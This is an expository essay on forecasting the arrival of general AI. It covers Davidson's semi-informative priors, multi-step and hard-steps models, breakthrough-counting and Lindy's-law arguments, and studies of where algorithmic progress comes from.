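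The first-year chance matters more than any other input. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional choice, treats every possible chance of success as equally likely, which makes the first-year chance 1/2. The founders of the field should then have been 91% confident of success within ten years, as Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out. Davidson instead looked at technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, inventions that transformed work, and the time mathematicians took to settle well-known conjectures. These comparisons suggested a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The ends of that range give a 1.5% and an 8.9% chance of success by 2036.

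The 64 years of failure have little effect on the forecast. A forecaster who ignored them and stayed at 1/300 would give 5.2% instead of 4.2%. The effect is small because anyone who expected general AI to take centuries should not be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 64 years. A forecaster can therefore reach a very low forecast only by believing at the outset that the problem was extremely hard.

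Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power behind the largest training run. Both were growing quickly, so the years before 2036 would contain many more trials. The central forecast rose to 8% using research and 15% using computing power. Davidson's overall forecast, which combined all three definitions and gave some weight to general AI being impossible, was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

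### Several goals at once

General AI may need several abilities, such as memory, planning and learning from few examples. In the first extension of the model, achieving each ability is a separate goal with its own unknown chance of success, and people can work on all the goals from the start. General AI arrives when they have met the last one. The model assumes the goals are independent, so the chance of having met them all by some date is the product of the separate chances.

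Adding goals delays general AI if everything else stays the same. A second goal with a first-year chance of 1/300 cuts the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 1.4%. But the 1/300 figure came from past technologies that had often needed several breakthroughs too, so it already allowed for them. Davidson therefore kept the chance of general AI within the first 100 years at 25% and made each goal easier as the number of goals grew. The first-year chance for each goal rises to about 1/100 with two goals and 1/17 with ten.

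On this basis, more goals made general AI by 2036 more likely:

| First-year chance with one goal | Chance within 100 years | By 2036, one goal | By 2036, two goals | By 2036, 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The reason is that a project with many goals is very unlikely to finish in its first few decades. If the 100-year total has to stay at 25%, the probability that the early years lose must go to later ones. Here is how the model divides it in the middle row:

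| Goals | By 2020 | 2021–2036 | 2037–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| 100 | 11.6% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

The effect levels off, and even an unlimited number of goals would give only about 7% by 2036.

The forecast also depends on the period over which the forecaster holds the chance of success fixed. Suppose the first-year chance is 1/1000 with one goal. With 100 goals, keeping the 100-year chance fixed gives a 2.9% chance by 2036, but keeping the 500-year chance fixed gives only about 0.1%. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident in such a pessimistic model but reasonable to give it some weight. The rise from 4.2% to 6.9% therefore follows from one particular belief about the first century of research, and is no evidence that a longer list of requirements brings general AI closer.

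### If several goals remain

The model assumes that at least one goal was still unmet in 2020, but not how many. With two goals and a 25% chance of success within 100 years, there is a 56% chance that only one was left in 2020 and a 44% chance that both were. The chance of general AI by 2036 is 8.9% in the first case and 0.8% in the second. The 5.4% forecast is the weighted average of the two, and nearly all of it comes from the first case.

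Someone who knows that both goals remain should therefore give 0.8%. In an appendix, Davidson shows the same effect with a much more optimistic starting point, a first-year chance of 1/2 for every goal:

| Goals known to remain in 2020 | All met by 2036 | All met by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

These figures depend on the assumption that the goals are independent, which Davidson calls "fairly unrealistic". If there were a thousand goals at the start and researchers had met 997 of them, the model would still give a 0.8% chance of meeting the last three by 2036, because the 997 successes don't change its estimates for the remaining goals. If all thousand goals instead had the same rate, meeting 997 of them in 64 years would imply a rate of about 9% per year, and the chance of meeting the last three by 2036 would be about 45%.

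Real gaps in AI probably lie between these extremes. Success with language and images is some evidence that the same methods will work on memory or planning, but a problem those methods have failed to solve may be unlike the ones they solved. A forecaster who lists three missing abilities still has to decide how much weight to give the earlier successes, and that decision can change the answer by a factor of more than 50.

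### Steps in order

The second extension is closer to a hard-steps model because work on each step can begin only when the previous one is complete. Each step again has its own unknown chance of success, and researchers can complete at most one per year. This version has no simple formula, so Davidson simulated it, again keeping the 100-year chance fixed.

In the ten-step model, general AI can't arrive in the first nine years, and its yearly chance of arriving stays low for decades. After about 50 years, that chance overtakes the yearly chance in the one-step model, and from then on the two stay within a factor of about two of each other.

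Davidson attributes this to uncertainty about how many steps researchers have already completed. After 50 years, they may have only one step left. The unknown rates also help to make the models agree in the long run. If a chain is still unfinished after a very long time, one of its steps is probably extremely slow, so the chain behaves much like a single step. In an Erlang chain, whose steps all have the same known rate, the yearly chance of completion climbs towards the rate of one step and stays there, whereas in Davidson's model it eventually falls again if the chain remains unfinished for long enough.

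Davidson rejected any chain with so many steps that success by 2020 was practically impossible, because nobody in 1956 had good grounds for ruling out success by then. This is a judgement about what was reasonable to believe before the research began, not about how many steps there actually were. Davidson left uncertainty about the number of steps, and alternative routes to general AI, for later work.

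### What has happened to these forecasts

Davidson's numbers reflect what one could conclude in 2021 without looking at AI itself. If we add the six years from 2021 to 2026, in which general AI did not arrive, the basic version with a first-year chance of 1/300 gives a 2.6% chance of general AI by 2036. The forecast has fallen mainly because fewer years remain before 2036. New AI capabilities since 2021 cannot raise it, because the model updates only on whether general AI has arrived. Davidson presented the result as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence such as these new capabilities.

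Forecasters who did use such evidence were already far more optimistic. A review by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared forecasts from around 2022, though their definitions of the target differed:

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 11% | After 2100 |
| Median Group's model | 8% | After 3000 |
| Ajeya Cotra's model, based on computing power | 47% | 2052 |
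| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | 63% | 2039 |

Epoch AI suggests that the long tails of the first two models mostly represent futures in which general AI needs several breakthroughs nobody has foreseen. The models based on computing power leave those futures out because they extrapolate from inputs we already understand. Expectations have since moved even further from the step-based models, for example with Hassabis's forecast of two to three years.

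### A list of past insights

The Median Group tried to measure progress in insights directly. Its researchers compiled a dated list of major technical advances in AI and built an interactive model based on it. They assumed that more computing power alone would not keep extending what AI can do, according to a statement quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*.

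According to Epoch AI, the list covered discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s design that helped neural networks remember earlier parts of a sequence. The group fitted a straight line to the number of discoveries since 1945. The user then estimates how likely it is that people have already found each possible share of the required insights, and the model extends the line until the share reaches 100%.

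Suppose insights have arrived at a steady rate for 80 years and will continue to do so. If those found so far are half of what general AI needs, the rest will take another 80 years. If they are 80%, the rest will take 20 years, and if they are 90%, about nine.

The number of insights on the list does not affect the date this calculation gives. A list of 50 insights and a list of 200 give the same date if both grew steadily over the same period and the user gives the same share. The list can support the claim that progress has been steady, if such lists can be trusted, but the date depends mostly on the user's guess of the share.

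Users who didn't want to guess could choose a Pareto distribution, which has a very long tail and so allows for nearly all the work lying ahead. Epoch AI reports a 4% chance of general AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. These figures are consistent with a Pareto distribution that gives only about a 15% chance that general AI needs no more than twice as many insights as had been found by the late 2010s. That is a strong assumption, and a list of past insights can't confirm it.

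Davidson's basic model also gives about 8% by 2050, although it counts years rather than insights. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because, in both models, the forecaster starts out very uncertain about the total amount of work and learns only that decades of effort have not been enough.

The Median Group's model also leaves out the randomness of individual discoveries. Once the user sets the share of insights already found, the rest arrive at a steady rate, like a long run of small steps. The model can't represent a field that has found 95% of its insights and then waits 50 years for the last one. Epoch AI's staff gave the model 3% of their combined trust, compared with 28% for Davidson's and 50% for Cotra's. They noted that a straight-line projection could be too optimistic if researchers had found the easy insights first, or too pessimistic if growing investment sped up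 discovery.

### Multiplying the probabilities of necessary events

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a far lower estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). Their target is more demanding than general AI, because the systems must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labour. They listed ten necessary events and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

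Five of the events are achievements:

- Someone invents the algorithms (60%).
- AI learns faster than humans do (40%).
- Running it costs less than $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work (16%).
- Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers (60%).
- The supply of chips and electricity grows enormously (46%).

The other five steps are that regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and economic depression do not derail progress. The probabilities of these steps range from 70% to 95%. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

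Much of this pessimism comes from a target that includes low cost, robots and mass production. Someone interested only in cognitive ability could drop those requirements, and the remaining seven probabilities multiply to about 9%. This adjustment is rough because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the later probabilities assuming the dropped events had happened.

Yudkowsky calls the main danger in this kind of argument the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump won the following year.

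Part of the problem is that people adjust too little for success in the earlier stages. A candidate who has passed three stages, each given a 50% chance, is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should give the fourth a higher chance. Suppose a project must pass five stages, each with a 50% chance. If the stages are independent, the chance of passing them all is about 3%. But suppose the project is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance at every stage. Each stage considered alone still has a 50% chance, but the chance of passing all five is about 30%.

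The events on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list could easily depend on one another like this. If someone has invented algorithms that learn faster than people do, AI can probably help to design cheaper chips and better robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders stated their probabilities conditionally, so multiplying them is valid. The objection is that people find it hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough to give the later ones high enough probabilities. Small errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Moving each of the ten probabilities halfway to 100% would raise the product from 0.4% to 12%.

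Yudkowsky also complains that a list of necessary events tends to leave out alternative routes. For example, AI might do most valuable work without learning faster than humans if developers could train one system slowly and then copy it. The product of the events' probabilities is right only if each event is necessary.

Multiplying probabilities can still be useful. Some goals do have many independent requirements, and people often underestimate how unlikely it is to meet them all. The fallacy is a reason to check the conditional probabilities and look for other routes to the goal, but it doesn't show that the true probability is high.

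A product of this kind gives the chance of success by 2043, but we can't use it to work out whether the chance would be much higher by 2044, or how to revise the forecast if an event happens ten years early. We can work out both with a waiting-time model, because it specifies a rate for each step and whether the steps have to come in order.

The order matters because steps in a sequence have to share the available time. Suppose that general AI needs two insights, each with an expected time of five years. Each alone has an 86% chance of arriving within ten years, and multiplying the two chances gives 75%. But if work on the second can begin only after the first has arrived, the chance of getting both is 59%. Multiplication still works if the forecaster lowers the second probability to 69%, the chance that the second insight arrives in time given that the first one did, but finding that number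 requires a model of how long each insight takes. With six hard steps, multiplying the unadjusted chances overstates the probability by the factor of 720 mentioned earlier.

### Models with continuous progress

Most influential models today have no separate steps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how this approach developed. Moravec based his forecasts on the brain's processing speed. In 1988 he predicted a date of 2010, and in 1999 he changed it to 2040. In 2020 Cotra instead estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system like the brain. Cotra also treated better algorithms as an equivalent increase in computing power, and called the total "effective compute". Later models, including one by Davidson, added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

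Under the effective compute measure, insights appear as a growth rate, because the transformer and hundreds of smaller improvements all count as ways to get more from the same hardware. The measure doesn't represent any insight that no amount of effective compute can replace.

The AI Futures Model also uses METR's measurements of how long a software task AI can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. It projects how this task length will grow with effective compute until AI can automate coding. In the model, research gets gradually harder as people use up the easier ideas, while AI does more and more of the work. All these quantities change smoothly.

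A user who suspects that an insight is missing can assume slower growth in algorithmic efficiency, or require AI to complete much longer tasks before it counts as able to automate coding. Both changes delay the result, but neither produces a halt of unpredictable length, which we would expect if general AI still required one difficult idea.

Such modelling choices can affect a forecast as much as new data. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), changes to the model since April 2025 shifted the median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly by better modelling how AI contributes to research. The 2026 updates moved the forecasts earlier, Kokotajlo's by more than a year.

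A forecaster can add a missing insight to a continuous model by hand. Suppose the model predicts general AI in three years, but the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that general AI also needs an insight that people are already looking for and that is expected to take ten years to find. The median forecast is still three years, but there is an 11% chance that general AI takes more than ten years and a 4% chance that it takes more than twenty. The median would move only if the forecaster thought it more than about two-thirds likely that the insight was necessary. Two people can therefore give the same median date while disagreeing considerably about whether anything is missing.

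## Do past AI breakthroughs show when the next will come?

The obvious way to estimate how fast breakthroughs arrive is to count past ones. Suppose AI research has produced five in 70 years, one after another. If they all had the same constant rate, the best estimate of that rate is one every 14 years. At that rate, the next would take 14 years on average, with a 51% chance of arriving within ten years.

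A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. Perhaps each breakthrough was a hard step with an expected time of 700 years, and the field has been extraordinarily lucky. Past luck doesn't make the next step easier, so the chance of another breakthrough within ten years would be only 1.4%.

The dates of the breakthroughs can't settle this. If exactly five steps with the same rate fall within 70 years, their dates are distributed like five points dropped at random on a line, whether the rate is moderate or tiny. The gaps average just under 12 years in both cases. All the evidence about the rate is in the count. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of exactly five breakthroughs in 70 years is (70λ)⁵ × e^(−70λ) / 5!, which gives these results:

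| Expected time per breakthrough | Chance of exactly five in 70 years | Chance of the next within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 3.8% | 76% |
| 14 years | 18% | 51% |
| 28 years | 6.7% | 30% |
| 70 years | 0.3% | 13% |
| 140 years | 0.02% | 7% |
| 700 years | 0.0000075% | 1.4% |

The record is about two million times less likely if breakthroughs take 700 years each than if they take 14.

Several of the rates in between are still plausible, but averaging over them hardly changes the forecast. Suppose a forecaster initially treats every order of magnitude for the rate as equally likely. After n breakthroughs in T years, the chance of another within the next t years is 1 − (T/(T + t))^n. With five breakthroughs in 70 years, the chance of another within ten years is 49%.

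### No hidden pool of failures

Carter's model also makes the history of any particular planet extremely improbable, but this isn't evidence against the model because of an observation selection effect, since planets that fail have nobody to study the record. This effect doesn't apply to AI research. If nobody had improved on the neural networks of the 1950s, people would still be here and could see that the field had stalled. The success we observe is therefore real evidence, and the full factor of two million applies. Someone who started out 99.9% sure of the 700-year figure, and gave the 14-year figure the other 0.1%, should now give the 700-year figure about a 0.04% chance.

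A weaker kind of selection may still matter, since people discuss AI's record partly because the field has done well. If a thousand equally ambitious fields had begun 70 years ago, all facing steps this hard, the chance that any of them would have had five breakthroughs by now would be about 1 in 13,000. More than ten million such fields would be needed to make one success likely. We could also count the unsuccessful fields, because failed research programmes leave behind papers and people who funded them.

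### Why the next step could still be hard

The factor of two million is evidence that the past steps were not all hard, but not that the next one will be easy. If the next step's difficulty is unrelated to theirs, the record can't help predict when it will come. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the next step takes 14 years on average, like the others, and a 20% chance that it is hard and takes 700 years on average. The chance of a breakthrough within ten years is then 41%. If ten years pass without one, the chance that the step is hard rises from 20% to 33%.

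Researchers also tend to solve easier problems first, so the past rate overstates the future rate. Suppose nine problems were open from the start, with expected solution times of 5, 10, 20 years and so on, doubling up to 1,280. After 70 years, researchers would have solved about five on average, the same number as before. But most of the quick ones would already be solved, so the chance of solving another within ten years would be about 17%.

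Hindsight causes a different problem, because people counted the transformer as a requirement for general AI only after it worked. Suppose that at any time, 50 ideas could have served as the next breakthrough, and each would take an expected 700 years to find. One of them would turn up every 14 years on average. If general AI needs one specific idea, the expected wait for it could still be 700 years.

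### What counts as a breakthrough?

Alexander's list in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives roughly five breakthroughs in 70 years. The entries are neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer and language models (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022), and models that reason step by step (2024). Counting from 1956, the gaps are 11, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, and another two years have passed since the last entry.

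Four of the five later entries fall in the last 16 years. If breakthroughs came at a constant rate, that many would fall in that period only about 1% of the time, although choosing the 16 years to fit the cluster makes this look more surprising than it is.

One possible reason for the cluster is that people remember recent advances better. Readers who replied to the essay at Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the list leaves out backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network with several layers. Backpropagation became widely known through a 1986 paper, and adding that date splits the 43-year gap into gaps of 19 and 24 years. Only about 5% of records with five random dates would have a gap of 43 years or more, but a 24-year gap is close to the average longest gap for six random dates, which is 26 years. Leaving out one advance can therefore make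 an ordinary record look as though the field stalled for decades and then sped up.

The other entries are open to dispute too. One reader dated deep learning to 2012, when a network called AlexNet showed what training on graphics chips could do. Another thought the transformer was only a clever improvement on existing designs. The list also traces the ancestors of today's language models, so it omits expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. A list from the 1980s would surely have included them. The Median Group's list of insights, by contrast, goes back to China's Han dynasty, according to *More Insight Timelines*.

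Here is how the formula above turns different versions of Alexander's list into forecasts:

| Breakthroughs counted | Record | Next within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without chatbots and reasoning models | 3 in 70 years | 33% |
| All five after the 1950s | 5 in 70 years | 49% |
| With backpropagation added | 6 in 70 years | 55% |
| Only those since 2010 | 4 in 16 years | 86% |

The kind of breakthrough being forecast also differs between rows. Someone who counts reasoning models as a breakthrough should expect another advance of that size fairly soon, but it might not be large enough to fill the remaining gaps.

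### Forecasting from the last breakthrough alone

Alexander's own forecast uses only the time since the last breakthrough of a given size. It relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the rule with a geyser. An eruption within the next hour is quite likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

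If the last event was *a* years ago, the rule gives a chance of *t*/(*a* + *t*) that the next comes within *t* years. This is the formula above with a single breakthrough. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for something equally revolutionary, with a 25% chance within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, the median is 16 years, with a 25% chance within about five. Alexander concludes that even people who think general AI needs a new paradigm should take early arrival seriously.

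One reader objected that the rule would have predicted a 40-year wait in 2007, just before deep learning took off, and a one-year wait in 2011. Alexander replied that the aim was to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, with more weight on recent ones because conditions may have changed. But the rule uses only the time since the last breakthrough, so it doesn't average anything.

Despite these swings, the rule would be too early as often as too late if people used it at random moments, because its median is too early in the first half of any gap between breakthroughs and too late in the second half. But another reader noted that people don't ask at random moments. They are probably most interested in forecasting AI soon after a breakthrough, which would make the rule's forecasts too early.

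The rule also gives a date only for the next breakthrough. Another reader suggested that sceptics could suppose general AI is 20 to 100 new paradigms away. At one every 14 years, 20 paradigms would take 280 years. Alexander's argument shows that the next paradigm might come soon, but we'd need other evidence to think it will be the last one needed.

### Measuring time by effort

Growing effort could also explain why so many breakthroughs are recent. Suppose research effort grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously, for 70 years. The total effort up to year t is proportional to e^(0.1t) − 1, so about half of the 70-year total comes in the last seven years.

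Suppose there are three steps, evenly spaced in effort time. They come when researchers have done a quarter, half and three-quarters of the total work, at about years 56, 63 and 67. On a calendar, the field seems to achieve nothing for 56 years and then speed up, although each step took the same amount of work.

This table applies the same correction to Alexander's list, with backpropagation added. It shows how much of the 70 years had passed by each date, and how much of the total effort had been done.

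| Breakthrough | Share of the 70 years | Share of effort, 5% growth | Share of effort, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Backpropagation, 1986 | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 77% | 43% | 20% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 87% | 63% | 41% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 94% | 81% | 67% |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 97% | 90% | 82% |

If effort grew by 10% a year, the recent cluster disappears, and the last four breakthroughs are spread fairly evenly over the total effort. But the first two now look suspiciously early, since both came within the first 2% of that effort. If breakthroughs came at a constant rate per unit of effort, two of six would fall that early less than 1% of the time. Early researchers may have had easier problems, or the standard for inclusion on the list may be lower for the field's founders.

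The forecast depends heavily on whether we measure time in calendar years or in research effort. If effort has grown 10% a year, the current year's effort is about a tenth of the 70-year total. If that total produced five breakthroughs, researchers should now make one about every two years, even if effort stops growing. Counting by calendar years instead gives one every 14 years.

That forecast assumes that each new breakthrough takes no more work than the last. Alexander argues that ideas get harder to find, but that a growing number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances about constant. If the work needed for a breakthrough has also grown by 10% a year, the two trends cancel and the average wait is 14 years again. Alexander gives no figures for this, but expects AI to advance faster than the usual pattern because the number of researchers has grown unusually fast and AI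 will soon help with the research.

Growing effort also makes the sceptic's position less extreme. If each step needs ten times as much work as the field has done in its history, five successes are still about two million times less likely than at the moderate rate. But another ten years of 10% annual growth would add 1.7 times as much work as the previous 70 years, so the chance of a breakthrough in that time would be 16%, compared with 1.4% if effort were constant.

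### How large does a breakthrough have to be?

Researchers can avoid some of the arguments about lists of breakthroughs by measuring how much each advance helped. A common measure is how much it reduces the computing power needed to reach the same performance. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI companies regularly find improvements that cut this requirement by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes find one that cuts it by a factor of two, and occasionally by ten. The number of breakthroughs therefore depends on how large an improvement must be to count as one.

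Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which advances made language models more efficient to train. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. The researchers changed one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most components changed the requirement by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped, so all the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a factor of 7.9 rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

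To explain the much larger historical figure, they trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy level of performance to 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Advance | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data (the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022) | 3.7-fold |
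| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and adding the Chinchilla correction brings the share to 88%. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress is "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest", with long periods of refinement between rare changes in architecture.

This weakens the case for treating the efficiency trend as evidence of a steady supply of ideas. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, illustrates why with a hypothetical. Suppose the advantage of transformers over LSTMs is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers had adopted transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones, the usual method would still record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, although nobody had improved them. The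 trend can therefore stay smooth through a long period without a large new idea.

One large advance is very little evidence about how long we usually wait for the next. If we count only advances on the scale of the transformer, there was one in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. The chance of exactly one is 24% if they come every five years on average and 18% if they come every 50, so we can barely distinguish the two rates from this record. Yet the chance of another within ten years is 86% at the five-year rate and 18% at the 50-year rate.

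The transformer's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds the argument plausible but points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and they suggest that better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

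### Better data and new abilities

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model designs and public datasets, with one design and one dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The comparison starts after the transformer was introduced, so the result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that later changes to the design were fairly small. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many design changes were valuable because they made it possible to train larger models at all.

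Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the gains, but sees signs that new algorithms have begun to contribute more. Millidge attributes progress from 2022 to 2024 largely to scaling up, and says laboratories have since made bigger changes to their model designs. Even the success of reinforcement learning depended partly on data, because models first had to become good enough to earn some reward on their own.

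Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* goes further and attributes all four of its big breakthroughs in language models to new sources of data. If that is right, the dates of breakthroughs partly reflect when the data became available, so they are a poor measure of how long researchers needed to find the ideas. Better data can still involve an insight, since someone has to invent the method for selecting it. But Patel and Han mostly tested collections selected from the same archive of web pages, and they note that developers can improve a fixed stock of text only so far.

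Measuring efficiency also leaves out advances that give models new abilities. Byrnes lists training on human feedback and long reasoning, two of the six entries on Alexander's list, among the important changes that efficiency doesn't capture well. The Chinchilla correction, which comes second in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, isn't on Alexander's list. The list and the analysis both have an entry for 2022, but for different advances, and the transformer is the only large advance they share.

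Even a good measure may miss the most recent breakthrough. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about sixfold at one small scale and grew to 26-fold with 30 times as much computing power. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an advance can look modest until someone tries it at scale, and that some might even make small models worse. The next breakthrough may therefore already be in a published paper whose results look unremarkable.

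## Do research insights arrive as the model assumes?

In Carter's model, nothing is learned from failures, and each step can begin only after the previous one is complete. Researchers, however, learn from failures, work on several problems at once and sometimes find a way around a problem instead of solving it. Some of these differences change how long general AI is likely to take but leave the hard steps evenly spaced, while others also make the spacing uneven.

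### Remembering what has failed

The lock-picker in Hanson's example spins the dials at random and may try the same combination twice. If there are N combinations, opening the lock takes N tries on average. Someone who never repeats a combination needs about N/2, because the right one is equally likely to come anywhere in the order.

For the same reason, hard steps stay evenly spaced. Before the search begins, each try has the same 1/N chance of being the one that succeeds, as long as the deadline comes before the combinations run out. Each failure makes the next try more likely to succeed, but fewer searches last that long, and the two effects cancel. Even spacing, which is only approximate for a search without memory, is exact to within a single try for a search with memory.

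Remembering failed ideas makes more difference when there is no deadline. Suppose researchers have 100 candidate ideas, one of which works, and can test one a year. If they remember their failures, the expected wait falls from about 50 years at the start to about 25 after 50 failures. If they pick an idea at random each year, the expected wait stays at 100 years, however many attempts have failed.

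This assumes that a failed test rules an idea out. In AI it often doesn't, because a good idea can fail from too little computing power or a bug in the code. If the right idea has a one-in-ten chance of working each time someone tries it, going through a list of N ideas in order, over and over, takes about 9.5N tries on average. Picking at random takes 10N, so remembering which ideas have been tried saves only about 5% of the tries.

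Feedback can save far more time. Hanson had in mind a mostly flat landscape, where a near miss looks no better than any other failure. The five-dial lock has 100,000 combinations and takes 100 hours to open on average. If each dial clicked at the right number, a lock-picker could set the dials one at a time and open the lock in about 28 tries, or less than two minutes.

Engineers can create this kind of feedback on purpose. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving artificially evolved systems a series of increasingly hard intelligence tests, so that small improvements show up. AI developers also measure how well a model predicts text, which lets them detect small gains. An insight is therefore more likely to be a hard step if partial progress toward it brings no measurable benefit.

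### Steps that build up

Some steps become more likely the longer people have worked on them. Hanson and colleagues include steps whose chance of completion within time t is proportional to t^m, where m is the power of the step. An ordinary hard step has a power of one. If the power is two, doubling the time makes completion four times as likely.

In their example, a species needs the right kind of eye, hand and stomach. The variety of each part grows steadily, so the chance that the right kind of any one part is available by time t is proportional to t, and the chance that all three are available is proportional to t³. An AI system might similarly need the right combination of network design, training method and data, each drawn from a growing stock of options.

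The power of a step determines how much of the window it takes up. The chance of completing three ordinary hard steps in a row is also proportional to t³, so a step with a power of three has the same timing as three ordinary steps. Replace every step in a chain with as many ordinary steps as its power, and write S for the sum of the powers. The window then contains S + 1 intervals with equal averages, counting the leftover time. A step with power m takes up m of these intervals, so its average share of the window is

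m / (S + 1)

and the leftover time averages 1/(S + 1). The formula also works for fractional powers. In that case the density of a set of waits is proportional to the product of the terms t^(m−1), one for each step, which gives a Dirichlet distribution with the same averages.

Here are the average shares for four chains of three steps:

| Powers of the steps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Left over |
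|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1, 1, 3 | 17% | 17% | 50% | 17% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| ½, 1, 1 | 14% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The steps in the second chain are not evenly spaced, but difficulty still has no effect on their average length. If the third step were a thousand times harder, success would be rarer, but the step would still take half the window on average. In the third chain, the chances of success start at zero and grow steadily, which is Aldous's case, reported in *New Hard Steps Results*. The steps still take equally long on average, but the leftover time is half as long as each step. The fourth chain includes a search that tries the most promising ideas first, so its chance of success falls over time.

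We can therefore infer only the sum of the powers from the leftover time. If Earth's remaining habitable time suggests five hard steps, it also fits one step that combined five rare ingredients. If general AI needs one very unlikely combination of three ingredients and arrives within ten years, it should take 7.5 years on average, compared with 5 years for a single ordinary hard step.

These powers apply to the time spent on one step. If success becomes more likely because the whole field is growing, effort time is the better correction.

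### Working on several problems at once

Suppose general AI needs three insights, each with an expected time of 10 years. If they have to come in sequence, they take 30 years on average. If researchers can look for all three from the start, the first takes 3.3 years on average, the second another 5, and the last another 10, for a total of 18.3 years. Ten such insights would take about 29 years if researchers could look for them all at once, compared with 100 years in sequence.

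The gaps between insights get longer even though none of the searches has slowed down. A field that works on its problems in parallel can therefore seem to be running out of ideas when it has fewer problems left to solve. But in cases where all the insights arrive before a tight deadline, the gaps are equal on average, as they are for hard steps in any order.

Working in parallel saves time only if there are enough people. Suppose the number of researchers is fixed and each search's rate is proportional to the number of people working on it. Dividing them among three problems makes each search three times slower. If people move to the remaining problems whenever one is solved, an insight still arrives every 10 years on average, and the total is again 30 years. If they stay with their original problems, the average total is 55 years. Parallel work helps most when adding people to a single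 problem would barely speed it up.

### Finding a way around an obstacle

If any one of several insights would be enough to get past an obstacle, the rates of the separate searches add up. When each insight has an expected time of 100 years, the chance of getting past the obstacle within ten years is 10% with one possible insight, 63% with ten and 99% with fifty, provided that people look for all of them at once. A step can therefore be easy even if each insight is hard to find. Even spacing applies only to obstacles that are still hard after the rates are added.

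Aldous showed that branching routes alone do not undermine the hard-steps result, but the number of routes can determine how many hard steps there are. Evolution explored many routes without anyone having to choose between them, whereas researchers can neglect a good route because few of them believe in it.

Having many possible routes to general AI doesn't mean it is near, because about 70 years without success are evidence about the combined rate of all the routes people could have taken. The more of these routes there are, the slower each is likely to be. Routes that cheaper computing made possible only recently are an exception. Hanson argued similarly in 1998 that if other, very different paths lead from dead matter to an expanding civilisation, the apparent emptiness of the universe means that the path we know must be even less likely to succeed.

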